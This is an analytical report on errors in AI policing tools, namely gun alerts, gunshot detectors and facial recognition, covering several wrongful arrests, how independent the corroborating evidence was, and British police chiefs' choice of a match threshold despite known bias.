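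On this timeline, the officers who drew their guns were responding to what sounded like a report from a person at the school, rather than deferring to an automated alert. It was reasonable for them to prepare for a gun, but that does not settle whether they needed to point weapons at teenagers or handcuff them. The principal may have believed the alert, missed the cancellation or acted in case the reviewers were wrong. The police department had the best chance to prevent the confrontation, because its facilitator had helped cancel the alert 17 minutes before the first patrol officer arrived.

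According to The Baltimore Banner, Omnilert and the school district both said that the technology had worked as intended, and the company mentioned the lighting. Their claim is defensible if the software is only meant to send doubtful pictures to people, but it does not cover the reviewers who allegedly passed the picture on or the arrangements for telling everyone that the alert was false. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and rejected the family's claim that the system was racially biased. The district announced that it would retrain staff.

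The four teenagers sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They allege that schools used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). *Omnilert Litigation*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, says the teenagers want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. No court has tested the allegations.

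### Gunshot detectors and the history of a street

In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined what officers found when they responded to gunshot alerts. Between January 2020 and May 2021, police received 50,176 alerts that ShotSpotter's reviewers had classed as probable gunfire. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, about 9 per cent. The inspectors could link about 2 per cent of the alerts to a documented stop of a person, though they may have missed others because of poor records.

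New York City's Comptroller, the city's chief auditor, reached a similar result in 2024. In the eight months the audit sampled, police confirmed shootings for 8 to 20 per cent of alerts. In June 2023, for example, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and could not establish what had happened in the other 771.

In response to the Chicago report, ShotSpotter said that a lack of physical evidence does not mean nobody fired a gun. People pick up cartridge cases, revolvers do not eject them, and witnesses may refuse to talk. The company, now called SoundThinking, also rejected the New York audit. It cites an accuracy rate of 97 per cent, which a consulting firm calculated from errors that police customers reported.

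The company is right that 9 per cent is not the system's precision, but the company's own figure is probably too high, because officers who find nothing seldom have a definite error to report. The 771 unresolved alerts in New York could include many real shots or very few. The audits do show that an officer responding to an alert will usually find no evidence of a shooting, and that anyone nearby may be the only person there to question.

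Officers have little choice about responding when a dispatcher sends them, and they are right to be careful when someone nearby may have a gun. The Chicago inspectors also found that, in some written reports, officers cited the frequency of ShotSpotter alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping people or patting them down. Neither the dispatch nor the possible danger explains this, because the officers were using past alerts as evidence about whoever was on the street.

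American courts allow officers to consider whether an area has a lot of crime, though that alone does not justify a stop. In Illinois v. Wardlow (2000), the Supreme Court upheld the stop of a man who ran from police in such an area. A record of gunshot alerts is weak evidence that an area has a lot of crime if police never established what caused most of them. Such records also exist only where a city has installed microphones, which in Chicago meant 12 of 22 police districts. Police could therefore search a resident of one of those districts partly because of earlier noises that nobody had confirmed as gunfire.

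## Corroboration and how wrongful arrests happened

Detectives who work from a retrospective face search usually have far more time to look for corroboration than an officer in the street. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft in January 2020, 15 months after the crime and about ten months after a search had returned his photograph. Police policies commonly require corroboration before an arrest, but in many cases that later proved mistaken, detectives had only asked somebody else to compare the same face.

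### What makes evidence independent

Corroboration has to be independent of the match. A detective can test a piece of evidence by asking whether it would probably have come out differently if the suspect were innocent. A fingerprint from the scene passes, because an innocent person's print would almost never match it. A colleague's opinion that two photographs look alike mostly fails, because the software returns look-alikes whether or not they are guilty. A criminal record adds very little if the search covered only custody photographs, since police have arrested everyone in that database.

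The test also applies to line-ups, in which a witness looks at photographs of the suspect and of several people whom police know to be innocent. The strength of the witness's choice depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that choice if the suspect is guilty divided by the chance of it if the suspect is innocent:

new odds of guilt = old odds × (chance of a pick if guilty ÷ chance of a pick if innocent)

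In an invented example, a suspect has a 20 per cent chance of being guilty, or odds of 1 to 4. The witness would pick the culprit 60 per cent of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 5 per cent of the time, a ratio of 12. If the witness picks the suspect, the odds rise to 3 to 1, or a 75 per cent chance of guilt.

Now suppose that police found the suspect through a face search. An innocent suspect will resemble the culprit, so the witness might pick them 40 per cent of the time. The ratio falls to 1.5, so the same choice raises the chance of guilt from 20 per cent to only about 27 per cent. The table shows what would happen in 100 such cases, 20 with guilty suspects and 80 with innocent ones.

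| How police found the suspect | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Chance that a picked suspect is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lead | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 75% |
| Face search | 12 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 27% |

In both rows, the witness is equally good at recognising the culprit, and the detective sees the witness point at the suspect's photograph. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Washington Post that when software has chosen a close look-alike, "Of course they're going to pick him."

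The 40 per cent figure may be too high for a witness who spent hours with the culprit and could notice differences that a blurred picture hides. It may be too low for someone who has seen only the video that police used for the search. If that person would pick an innocent look-alike as often as the culprit, the line-up adds no evidence against the suspect.

Evidence unrelated to the suspect's face can be much stronger than another face comparison. Suppose that phone records would place 80 per cent of culprits near the scene but only 2 per cent of innocent suspects. A record that placed this suspect there would raise the chance of guilt from 27 to 94 per cent, and one that placed them elsewhere would lower it to about 7 per cent. Such a check can clear an innocent look-alike, who may pass any number of face comparisons.

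Repetition can also make one match look like several. Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describe how a bank investigator emailed a fraud suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from facial recognition. Police in two other counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives thought she resembled the woman in the pictures, and she spent six months in jail. All three counties relied on the same search, although each new county may have seemed to strengthen the case against her.

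### What the Washington Post found in police records

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) is the broadest examination of how American police follow up face matches. Its reporters used government contracts, press reports and public records requests to identify 75 police departments with facial recognition technology. Forty shared records of cases where it had led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail for the reporters to tell whether officers had tried to corroborate the match.

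Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 (in 12 states) had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests went against the departments' own policies. Officers had often "confirmed" a match by comparing the faces themselves or by holding a line-up, according to *Arrested by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the project. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

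The figure of 15 out of 23 counts a department with one such arrest the same as a department with dozens, so it doesn't measure the share of arrests that lacked corroboration. Even the share of departments is uncertain. Among the 40 that shared records, it could be anywhere from 38 per cent, if none of the 17 with unclear records made such an arrest, to 80 per cent, if all of them did. Departments that keep and release records may also differ from those that don't. Some departments denied arresting anyone on a match alone but provided no supporting documents. The investigation does show that the practice was not confined to one or two badly run forces.

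Police sometimes arrest the right person without independent evidence. In Florence, Kentucky, the Post found four such arrests. One had led to a guilty plea, and the other cases were still pending. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended officers' freedom to use "common sense and available methods". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge allowed another man, whom Florence police had arrested after a face match, to sue the detective.

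The Post's main case shows how officers can weaken a line-up further. In St Louis, a search with a picture of a hooded man in a surgical mask returned Christopher Gatlin as a possible match for one of two men who had beaten a security guard, Michael Feldman. Feldman had a brain injury and told officers he remembered little. Body-camera video shows him putting Gatlin's photograph in the discard pile and pointing to another man. An officer then urged him to imagine the men in stocking caps, and Feldman chose Gatlin.

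If officers steer a witness towards their suspect, the witness may choose that person whether or not the suspect is guilty. The identification then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it is little evidence of guilt. A judge later excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the case. Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. Questioned in court by Gatlin's lawyer, the lead detective said he did not think the procedure was a reliable way to identify someone.

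### Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The shop's video was poorly lit, and the thief wore a hat and never looked directly at the camera. In March 2019 Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner for the state of Michigan, ran a search with a still from the video. Of the hundreds of photographs the software returned, she chose one of Williams from an expired driving licence. In her deposition, published by the ACLU (2023), she explained that she had "loved" the thickness of his lips and the pattern of his facial hair.

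A Detroit detective, Donald Bussa, then arranged for a colleague to show a line-up to a security consultant for Shinola, who had not been at the shop during the theft and had only watched the video. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that police had told the consultant about the face match, and that she compared the line-up with a still from the video. If so, she was repeating Coulson's comparison rather than identifying the thief from memory.

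The lawyers also allege that Bussa concealed these weaknesses from the magistrate who signed the arrest warrant, and that he never checked where Williams had been. Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. Police believed the same thief had stolen from other shops, and they had a licence plate linked to the thief that had no connection with Williams. The search had failed to return Williams's current licence photograph. This was a weak sign of a mistake, since a newer picture of the real thief should normally have matched at least as well as an old one.

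Two officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters, and police held him for about 30 hours. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, told the city's police commissioners that the detective had done "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Craig also estimated that the technology, used alone, would misidentify people 96 per cent of the time. The Michigan State Police declined to comment on Coulson's error but told the Post that it relies on investigators to corroborate its leads.

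No court ruled on the disputed allegations, because Detroit settled in June 2024, agreeing to pay $300,000 and adopt new rules on face searches. According to Kamani (2026), the city also paid Michael Oliver $110,000 in *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. Police had arrested Oliver in July 2019 after another false match, and he too sued Bussa. Yu and Wessler note that Oliver, unlike the suspect, had tattoos covering both arms.

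### Porcha Woodruff

Porcha Woodruff's arrest is the best documented of the five because both sides submitted evidence, which a judge reviewed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). On 29 January 2023, Laurence Walker told Detroit police that a man had taken his car at gunpoint. He suspected that a woman he had just spent several hours with was involved. The next day, a woman left his stolen phone at a petrol station, where a camera filmed her.

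The officer in charge, LaShauntia Oliver, requested a search using an image from the video. The image was not high-definition, and a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The software returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to Woodruff, a colleague reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. The judge, Judith Levy, found no evidence of how the investigator chose her.

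Another detective prepared the line-up, using a custody photograph of Woodruff from eight years earlier. The search had returned a different photograph of her, but using another photograph of the same look-alike does little to make a line-up independent. Walker picked Woodruff and said he was sure. His choice was stronger evidence than the Shinola consultant's because he had met the culprit, although he also believed that she might have drugged him.

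The man police found driving the stolen car had told them that the woman was a Facebook friend called Trinidad, so a search of his contacts might have led them to someone else. Woodruff's criminal record listed a tattoo on her right arm. Oliver read the record before she requested a warrant, and she had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video, but she did not mention this in her request. Levy thought the omission might have been negligent but was not deliberate or reckless, since a tattoo could have faded or been too small to see. Oliver also did not know that Woodruff was eight months pregnant, which a visit to Woodruff's home would have revealed.

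Officers arrested Woodruff on the morning of 16 February. Oliver testified that she realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff, but that a superior told her to continue with a short interview. She also testified that she could not "just disregard the warrant". She tried without success to reach the prosecutor, then told the magistrate that police had the wrong person. He replied that only a prosecutor or judge could dismiss the warrant. Police released Woodruff at seven that evening, and she went to hospital with contractions. The charges remained for another 19 days.

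Oliver applied for Woodruff's phone location records two days after the arrest, having already told the prosecutor that Woodruff was not the suspect. The records could have provided independent evidence before the arrest.

In August 2025 Levy ruled for Oliver. She called the arrest "troubling for many reasons", but found that the warrant request described enough evidence to justify it and that Woodruff had not shown that Oliver knowingly or recklessly misled anyone. Levy did not decide whether the face search had tainted the line-up. The ACLU had raised that argument, but Woodruff's side had declined to adopt it. Woodruff's lawyer said she would appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

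### Robert Dillon

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. A sheriff's office employee ran grainy security pictures through facial recognition software, which returned Robert Dillon, who lives more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports a similarity score of 93 per cent. Like the Met's threshold, that score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person.

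A restaurant employee picked Dillon from a line-up, and police obtained an arrest warrant. Dillon sued in June 2026, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) lists what he says police left out of the warrant application. An employee had described the suspect as a "regular" at the restaurant. Dillon lived five hours away and had told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. Police had also searched licence-plate reader records and found no sign of his car near the restaurant in the days around the crime.

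The plate search alone would have proved little, because Dillon could have travelled in another car or avoided the cameras. It was more informative alongside the employee's remark, because a regular customer living 300 miles away would have had to make the journey often. If the allegations are true, police did look for independent evidence, found that it pointed away from Dillon, and withheld it from the judge.

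According to the ACLU, Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024, but CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) dates the arrest to 2023. He pledged the title to his truck to raise bail and faced months of prosecution. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he sent them text messages showing he was at work on the day of the crime. Neither the ACLU nor Biometric Update reports a response from the police, and no court has tested Dillon's account.

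### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025 a woman in North Dakota used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks. Investigators ran a face search that returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away. Lipps faced eight felony charges. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July while she was looking after four children.

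Lipps spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. She was released on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then she had spent between five and six months in custody and had lost her home, car and dog.

Lipps is suing the city of Fargo and its former detective Lucas Heck for $10 million. She alleges that Heck knew she lived in Tennessee and did not match the description of the woman on video, and that he had found no unexplained money in her possession. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports her claim that police treated the match as probable cause without corroborating it. According to the suit, police in neighbouring West Fargo had considered the same result insufficient for charges. *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (CaraComp, 2026),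 a post by a face recognition vendor, gives no police response beyond a denial of wrongdoing.

Lipps also alleges that Heck did not disclose that the probe image was the photograph on the fake identity card, rather than a picture from the bank's cameras. Even an accurate match with that photograph could only identify the person pictured on the card, who may not have used it or had any part in the fraud. Comparing Lipps with the video would have been a more useful check than usual, because the software had not searched with an image from it. Lipps says the comparison would have counted in her favour.

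### Alvi Choudhury

Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, while he was working at his parents' home in Southampton, for a £3,000 burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* (Wilding and Booth) reports that Thames Valley Police had searched the national database with security-camera footage. The database held his photograph because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.

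Choudhury says the burglar looked about ten years younger and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. He offered officers evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. They still took him into custody and held him for almost ten hours. He says the officers who came to interview him admitted that once they compared his picture with the footage, they knew he was not the burglar.

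Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. The force said that investigators had relied on their "own visual assessment" after the match, and had not engaged in racial profiling. It had earlier told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Both explanations could be true, because biased software could have suggested a poor match that officers then accepted. But the visual assessment was a second opinion on the same resemblance that had made him a suspect, so it did not corroborate the match.

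### What the five arrests have in common

The table compares the five arrests. An asterisk marks details that rest on the arrested person's account.

| Person arrested | Check on the match | Contrary evidence within reach | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Line-up shown to someone who had seen only the video | His journey home; a plate linked to the thief* | About 30 hours |
| Woodruff | Line-up shown to the victim | Tattoo on her record; pregnancy | Less than a day |
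| Dillon | Line-up shown to a restaurant employee | "Regular" customer; no sightings of his car* | One night |
| Lipps | No independent check* | Bank records; different appearance* | Five to six months |
| Choudhury | Officers compared the pictures | Work meetings; apparent age* | Almost ten hours |

In all the documented checks, someone was again judging a face. Evidence of where the person had been could probably have cleared at least four of the five, and much of it was ordinary, such as bank records, text messages and a work calendar. Woodruff lived in the city where the crime took place, so evidence of her location might have been less conclusive, but her appearance ruled her out as soon as Oliver met her.

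Detectives should also have been more cautious when the matched person lived far from the crime. A statewide or national database can return someone with no known connection to the place where it happened. Living far away makes guilt less likely before any other evidence comes in, although it doesn't prove innocence, since criminals do travel. It also lets detectives test the match easily by asking what the person was doing that day.

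The failures differed in what police knew. The line-up in Williams's case could hardly have revealed the mistake, even if the consultant had tried her best. Walker could have noticed that Woodruff was the wrong woman but did not. More seriously, Dillon and Lipps allege that police already had evidence in their favour and left it out. Giving detectives more independent evidence will not help if they can ignore it or conceal it from a judge.

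The time each person lost depended little on the quality of the match. Lipps was in custody far longer than Choudhury mainly because she was in another state and stayed in jail until her lawyer produced the bank records. Woodruff remained charged for almost three weeks after Oliver stopped believing the charges. By then Oliver no longer trusted the face match, but she was obeying a warrant she had no power to cancel.

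### How many people have police wrongly arrested?

The Washington Post counted eight wrongful arrests in the United States by January 2025. Yu and Wessler listed 14 in April 2026, and the ACLU counted 15 in June. Two further cases bring the total to at least 17. In one of them, Florence police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio, who showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented a fraudulent cheque.

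The other is Jason Vernau, whom the Post includes but Yu and Wessler leave out. The software correctly identified him as the man in a Miami bank's video, but the bank had sent police footage of the wrong customer. He had cashed a legitimate cheque for $1,500 on the day someone else cashed a fraudulent one for $36,000. He spent three days in jail. Counting only people whom the software confused with someone else would reduce the total to 16. The total excludes British cases, which include Choudhury and a man to whom South Wales Police paid damages after holding him for 13 hours.

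These are minimum figures, and new cases can take years to emerge. Maryland's mistake about Kimberlee Williams became public almost five years after her arrest. The Post found that only seven states explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose their use of face recognition, so some defendants may never learn that a search led police to them.

A useful error rate for arrests would need a complete set of arrests that followed face matches and a reliable finding about who was guilty in each. Dividing the known wrongful arrests by the number of searches cannot show that errors are extremely rare, because the count of wrongful arrests is incomplete and most American departments do not have to report their searches. Even a full count of searches would be the wrong denominator, since many searches produce no suspect.

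The same gap limits what the list can show about race. Seven of the eight people in the Post's count were black, which is consistent with evidence that some software makes more errors with black faces. But the proportion could also reflect whom police search for, whose photographs they hold and which cases reach lawyers or reporters.

### Were these failures of software or of detective work?

Police and vendors often argue that a face search only provides a lead, so a wrongful arrest is the fault of the detective who failed to check it. Craig's criticism of the Williams investigation supports that view, and Biometric Update concludes that "the tools will fail if the police do". Vernau's case fits the argument best, because the software identified the right face and detectives could have found the mistake by checking the time of his transaction.

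Detectives made mistakes of this kind long before face recognition. The Post cites a database of American exonerations where 986 cases since 1989, more than a quarter of the total, involved a mistaken witness. Careful investigators can use the technology well. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators supplemented face matches with phone location data and social media posts.

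Independent checks could have prevented these arrests, as the software's defenders say, but that does not make the software harmless. Fargo detectives would have had no apparent reason to investigate a grandmother in Tennessee if a search had not returned her photograph. Searches of a large database regularly give detectives plausible suspects they would not otherwise have considered, and even a careful department will fail to rule out some who are innocent.

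A face search also makes ordinary detective work less reliable. In Woodruff's case, two colleagues approved the match, a different detective prepared the line-up, and the victim confidently picked the suspect. If the lead had come from a neighbour's tip, the same steps would have given Oliver much better grounds for an arrest. Oliver missed some warning signs, but a detective who followed every normal procedure could have made the same wrongful arrest. Detroit has since barred its officers from seeking a warrant based only on a face match and a line-up.

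Written warnings do not seem to have been enough to prevent wrongful arrests. The ACLU of Maryland told the state's police that in most of the known cases, officers had received a warning that a match was not a positive identification. A detective can learn from such a warning that more evidence is needed, but perhaps not that a line-up is a poor source of it. Officers who then held a line-up may have believed they were complying with the warning.

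The software can also be at fault. Wilding and Booth cite Home Office tests of the system that returned Choudhury's photograph. At certain settings, its false positive rate was 4.0 per cent for Asian faces and 5.5 per cent for black faces, compared with 0.04 per cent for white faces. Detectives using those settings would receive many more wrong candidates from some groups than from others.

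## What police organisations reward and punish

LaShauntia Oliver realised that Porcha Woodruff was the wrong woman as soon as she saw her, but interviewed her anyway because a superior told her to. Officers in London doubted that Shaun Thompson was the man on their watchlist but still demanded his fingerprints. Better information about the accuracy of face recognition would have changed little in either case, because the officers already suspected a mistake. An officer who acts on a doubtful alert may be weighing the trouble they would face for a wrongful stop against the trouble they would face for letting a real suspect go.

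### When a doubtful alert is worth acting on

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, provides a simple rule for this comparison. Suppose an officer thinks an alert has a chance p of being right. A wrongful stop has a cost, C_false, and so does missing a real suspect, C_miss. If the officer acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, because the officer pays only when the alert is false. If the officer ignores the alert, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting costs less when (1 − p) × C_false is smaller than p × C_miss, which rearranges to:

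act when p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

The answer depends on whose costs go into the formula. The figures below are invented.

| Whose costs | Wrongful stop | Missed suspect | Act when the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| The public's | 1 | 1 | 50% |

In this example, an alert has a 30 per cent chance of being right. The officer's expected personal penalty is 0.7 for acting on it and 2.7 for ignoring it, so the officer makes the stop. The expected harm to the public is 0.7 if the officer acts but only 0.3 if the officer ignores the alert. The officer has no automation bias and correctly believes that the alert is probably false.

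Under the two thresholds, the officer and the public would disagree about whether to make a stop on any alert with a precision between 10 and 50 per cent, which probably includes Roseville's unchecked plate alerts. At the Met's current precision, both would want the stop.

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the two costs, but the value of checking first depends on their size. With the officer's costs in the table, a check that settled the matter would be worth up to 0.7 at a 30 per cent chance, which may well justify a minute on the radio. If a wrongful stop cost the officer nothing, the threshold would fall to zero and the check would be worth nothing, so the officer would have no selfish reason to look at the plate again, however little effort it took.

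This model leaves a lot out. Officers rarely calculate, and many care about the people they stop. "Acting" can mean asking someone's name or pointing a gun at them, and a mistake does far more harm in the second case. A low threshold can also serve the public. If the suspect is wanted for murder, even a 10 per cent chance that the alert is correct may justify a polite question. Under the model, there is a problem only where the officer's threshold differs from the public's.

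### What officers stand to lose

The evidence on the consequences officers actually face is indirect and does not support any particular ratio between them. Failing to act can occasionally be disastrous for an officer. Florida prosecutors charged Scot Peterson, a sheriff's deputy, with child neglect because he did not confront the gunman at a school in Parkland in 2018. Texas prosecutors charged Adrian Gonzales, a school police officer, over the response to the 2022 shooting in Uvalde. Juries acquitted Peterson in 2023 and Gonzales in January 2026, but by then the public had blamed each man for years. An officer who hears a report of a gun at a school knows about such cases.

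An officer usually faces no consequences for missing a suspect. Los Angeles police took no action on 77 per cent of the plates that set off alerts during the two months of the city's audit, which would be unlikely if ignoring any alert endangered their careers. The risk probably depends on how serious the suspected crime is and whether anyone could later discover that the officer ignored an alert.

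Officers also often face few consequences for wrongful stops. Los Angeles does not fully document what happens after an alert, so a supervisor there could not reliably count an officer's mistaken stops. American law protects officers from most claims for damages brought against them personally. A publicised mistake did lead the whole department in Gunnison to abandon Flock alerts, but in that case an officer had stopped a driver at gunpoint, there was body-camera video of the stop, and the officer knew the driver's daughter.

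The consequences therefore look uneven for gun alerts and less so for stolen-car alerts. Police organisations face the same choice as their officers when they set a system's threshold, and in Britain they left written evidence of how they chose.

### The British threshold

In late 2023 the British government commissioned a test of the software that searches the Police National Database, while also working to increase the number of searches. The German company Cognitec supplied the software. *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the Home Office minister Sarah Jones, states that the department received early findings of possible bias in March 2024.

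Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned that September that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the probe image showed a woman, a black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. At the 2024 rate of roughly 250,000 searches a year, that would mean almost 9,000 fewer searches a month with a possible match.

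Forces complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit", and the following month the council reversed the decision to raise the threshold. Its documents, which Wilding and Boffey obtained, recorded that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but had badly damaged "operational effectiveness". Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024. The public heard in December 2025, when the Home Office published the test report. The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had learned of it only about a week earlier.

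The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 photographs. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. Any candidate above the threshold in the second set of searches is a false match.

| Threshold | Right person found, when in the database | False candidate returned, when not: everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
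|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate for black men was 0.4 per cent and for white women 0.1 per cent, so a search with a black woman's picture was by far the most likely to return an innocent person. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties, at 5.2 per cent, than for those aged 42 and over, at 0.1 per cent.

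The Home Office described these differences as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". The department and the police chiefs refused to disclose the threshold in use, but according to the department's summary of the test, the software at the police's setting finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower achieve that. This strongly suggests that the large differences between groups appeared at or near the setting police were using, and they would have been larger still if the threshold was 0.75.

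A stricter threshold also produces unequal results across ethnic groups. At 0.90 the software found 98 per cent of the Asian people in the database, 91 per cent of the white people and 87 per cent of the black people. But the harm of a strict threshold is that it misses some culprits, whereas a loose one puts innocent people's photographs in front of a detective.

The laboratory also pointed out that the choice of whom to search for can affect the result more than the software's bias. It estimated who the top false candidates would be at a threshold of 0.70 if the people in probe images had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as the people police arrest. Black women would make up 9 per cent of the false candidates and Asian men 27 per cent, compared with about 1 and 7 per cent of the arrests in the figures the laboratory used. The test database held equal numbers from each group, unlike the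 real one, so the true proportions will differ.

### Did police lose good leads or bad ones?

The forces' complaint should be taken seriously, because a possible match can lead to a violent offender. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* gives the example of Phillip Thompson, who was identified by a retrospective search and then admitted burgling 79 properties. If the higher threshold had hidden hundreds of people like him, many people outside the police would also have wanted it reversed.

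The laboratory's results predict a much smaller fall. If police had raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, and searches had performed as they did in the test, the share returning a possible match would have dropped from 56 per cent to about 51, not to 14. Two differences between the test and police work could explain the gap, and they have opposite implications.

The first is picture quality. The laboratory used mostly sharp photographs of people facing the camera, whereas police often have a blurred still from a shop. Poor pictures lower the similarity score of a correct match, so a strict threshold would exclude many real culprits. The other is the size of the database. The police hold about 100 times as many photographs as the laboratory used, so the software has far more chances to find a stranger who looks like the suspect. If database size is the explanation, many of the matches that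 vanished were of innocent people, and the forces were complaining about losing leads that would have wasted their time.

Both effects probably contributed. The 56 and 14 per cent figures count possible matches, whether or not they were correct, so they cannot show how much each effect contributed. The police chiefs could have checked a few hundred searches that returned no match under the new threshold to see how often the old match had led to independent evidence of guilt. Without such a check, the figures measured only how many possible matches police had lost, including any that were wrong.

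Officers noticed the missing leads immediately. Searches that had returned someone more than half the time now returned nobody in six cases out of seven, and each empty result belonged to an open investigation. Forces could count these results and present the total to their own national body.

False leads leave much less trace. A reviewer may reject a wrong candidate within minutes. If an officer visits the person and rules them out, the visit looks like any other enquiry, and the person may never learn that software prompted it. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database as of November 2025, but that count depends on forces recognising their own mistakes. Wilding and Boffey add that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match.

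The council's first response suggests that this imbalance mattered more than indifference to bias. Police chiefs raised the threshold when they learned of the bias. Forces across the country then complained, while the people on the other side of the trade-off did not know that anyone was making a choice about them.

### The government's defence and the new software

The Home Office argued that its human checks on every match prevent biased results from leading to biased investigations. The laboratory did not test those checks, and reviewers miss some wrong matches. If the software returns more wrong matches for one group, it will also send more innocent people from that group on to investigators, unless reviewers compensate. The police reissued their training and guidance, which reminded staff of safeguards that were already in place when the bias was discovered.

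Jones told Parliament in March 2026 that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, weighing fairness between groups against "the operational imperative to find true matches". In the decision rule's terms, one police leader estimates both C_false and C_miss for the whole country. The government has asked the police inspectorate to examine whether the searches have led to wrongful arrests. Its findings would provide some of the missing evidence on C_false.

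Newer software could have made it much easier to choose between catching suspects and protecting innocent people. The police were using a version that Cognitec released in 2020. *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, in Biometric Update, reports the company's claim that several later upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. Cognitec has an obvious interest in blaming the old version. Still, the police faced this conflict partly because the software had not been updated.

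The government chose a replacement from another company, Idemia. In the laboratory's test, the replacement found every person who was in the database and returned no false candidates for any group across a wide range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. These results do not guarantee the same performance on blurred security footage, so the tests in police use matter.

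In December 2025 the Home Office expected the new software to be operational in 2026. By November 2026, its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said forces could begin rolling it out "from next year". Forces still did not have the new software more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias.

### Counting arrests

Police forces and governments usually measure the success of these systems in arrests. The Home Office announcement credits fixed live facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. It also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year, but does not compare the area with similar places without cameras, so the fall may have had other causes.

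An arrest count includes mistakes. Colin McMahon, the roofer whom magistrates acquitted of stealing furniture, would count the same in the Met's total as a fugitive wanted for rape. The count also leaves out people police stop but don't arrest. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used live facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. Checking on the other 79 may have been worthwhile, but the arrest count doesn't show how police treated them.

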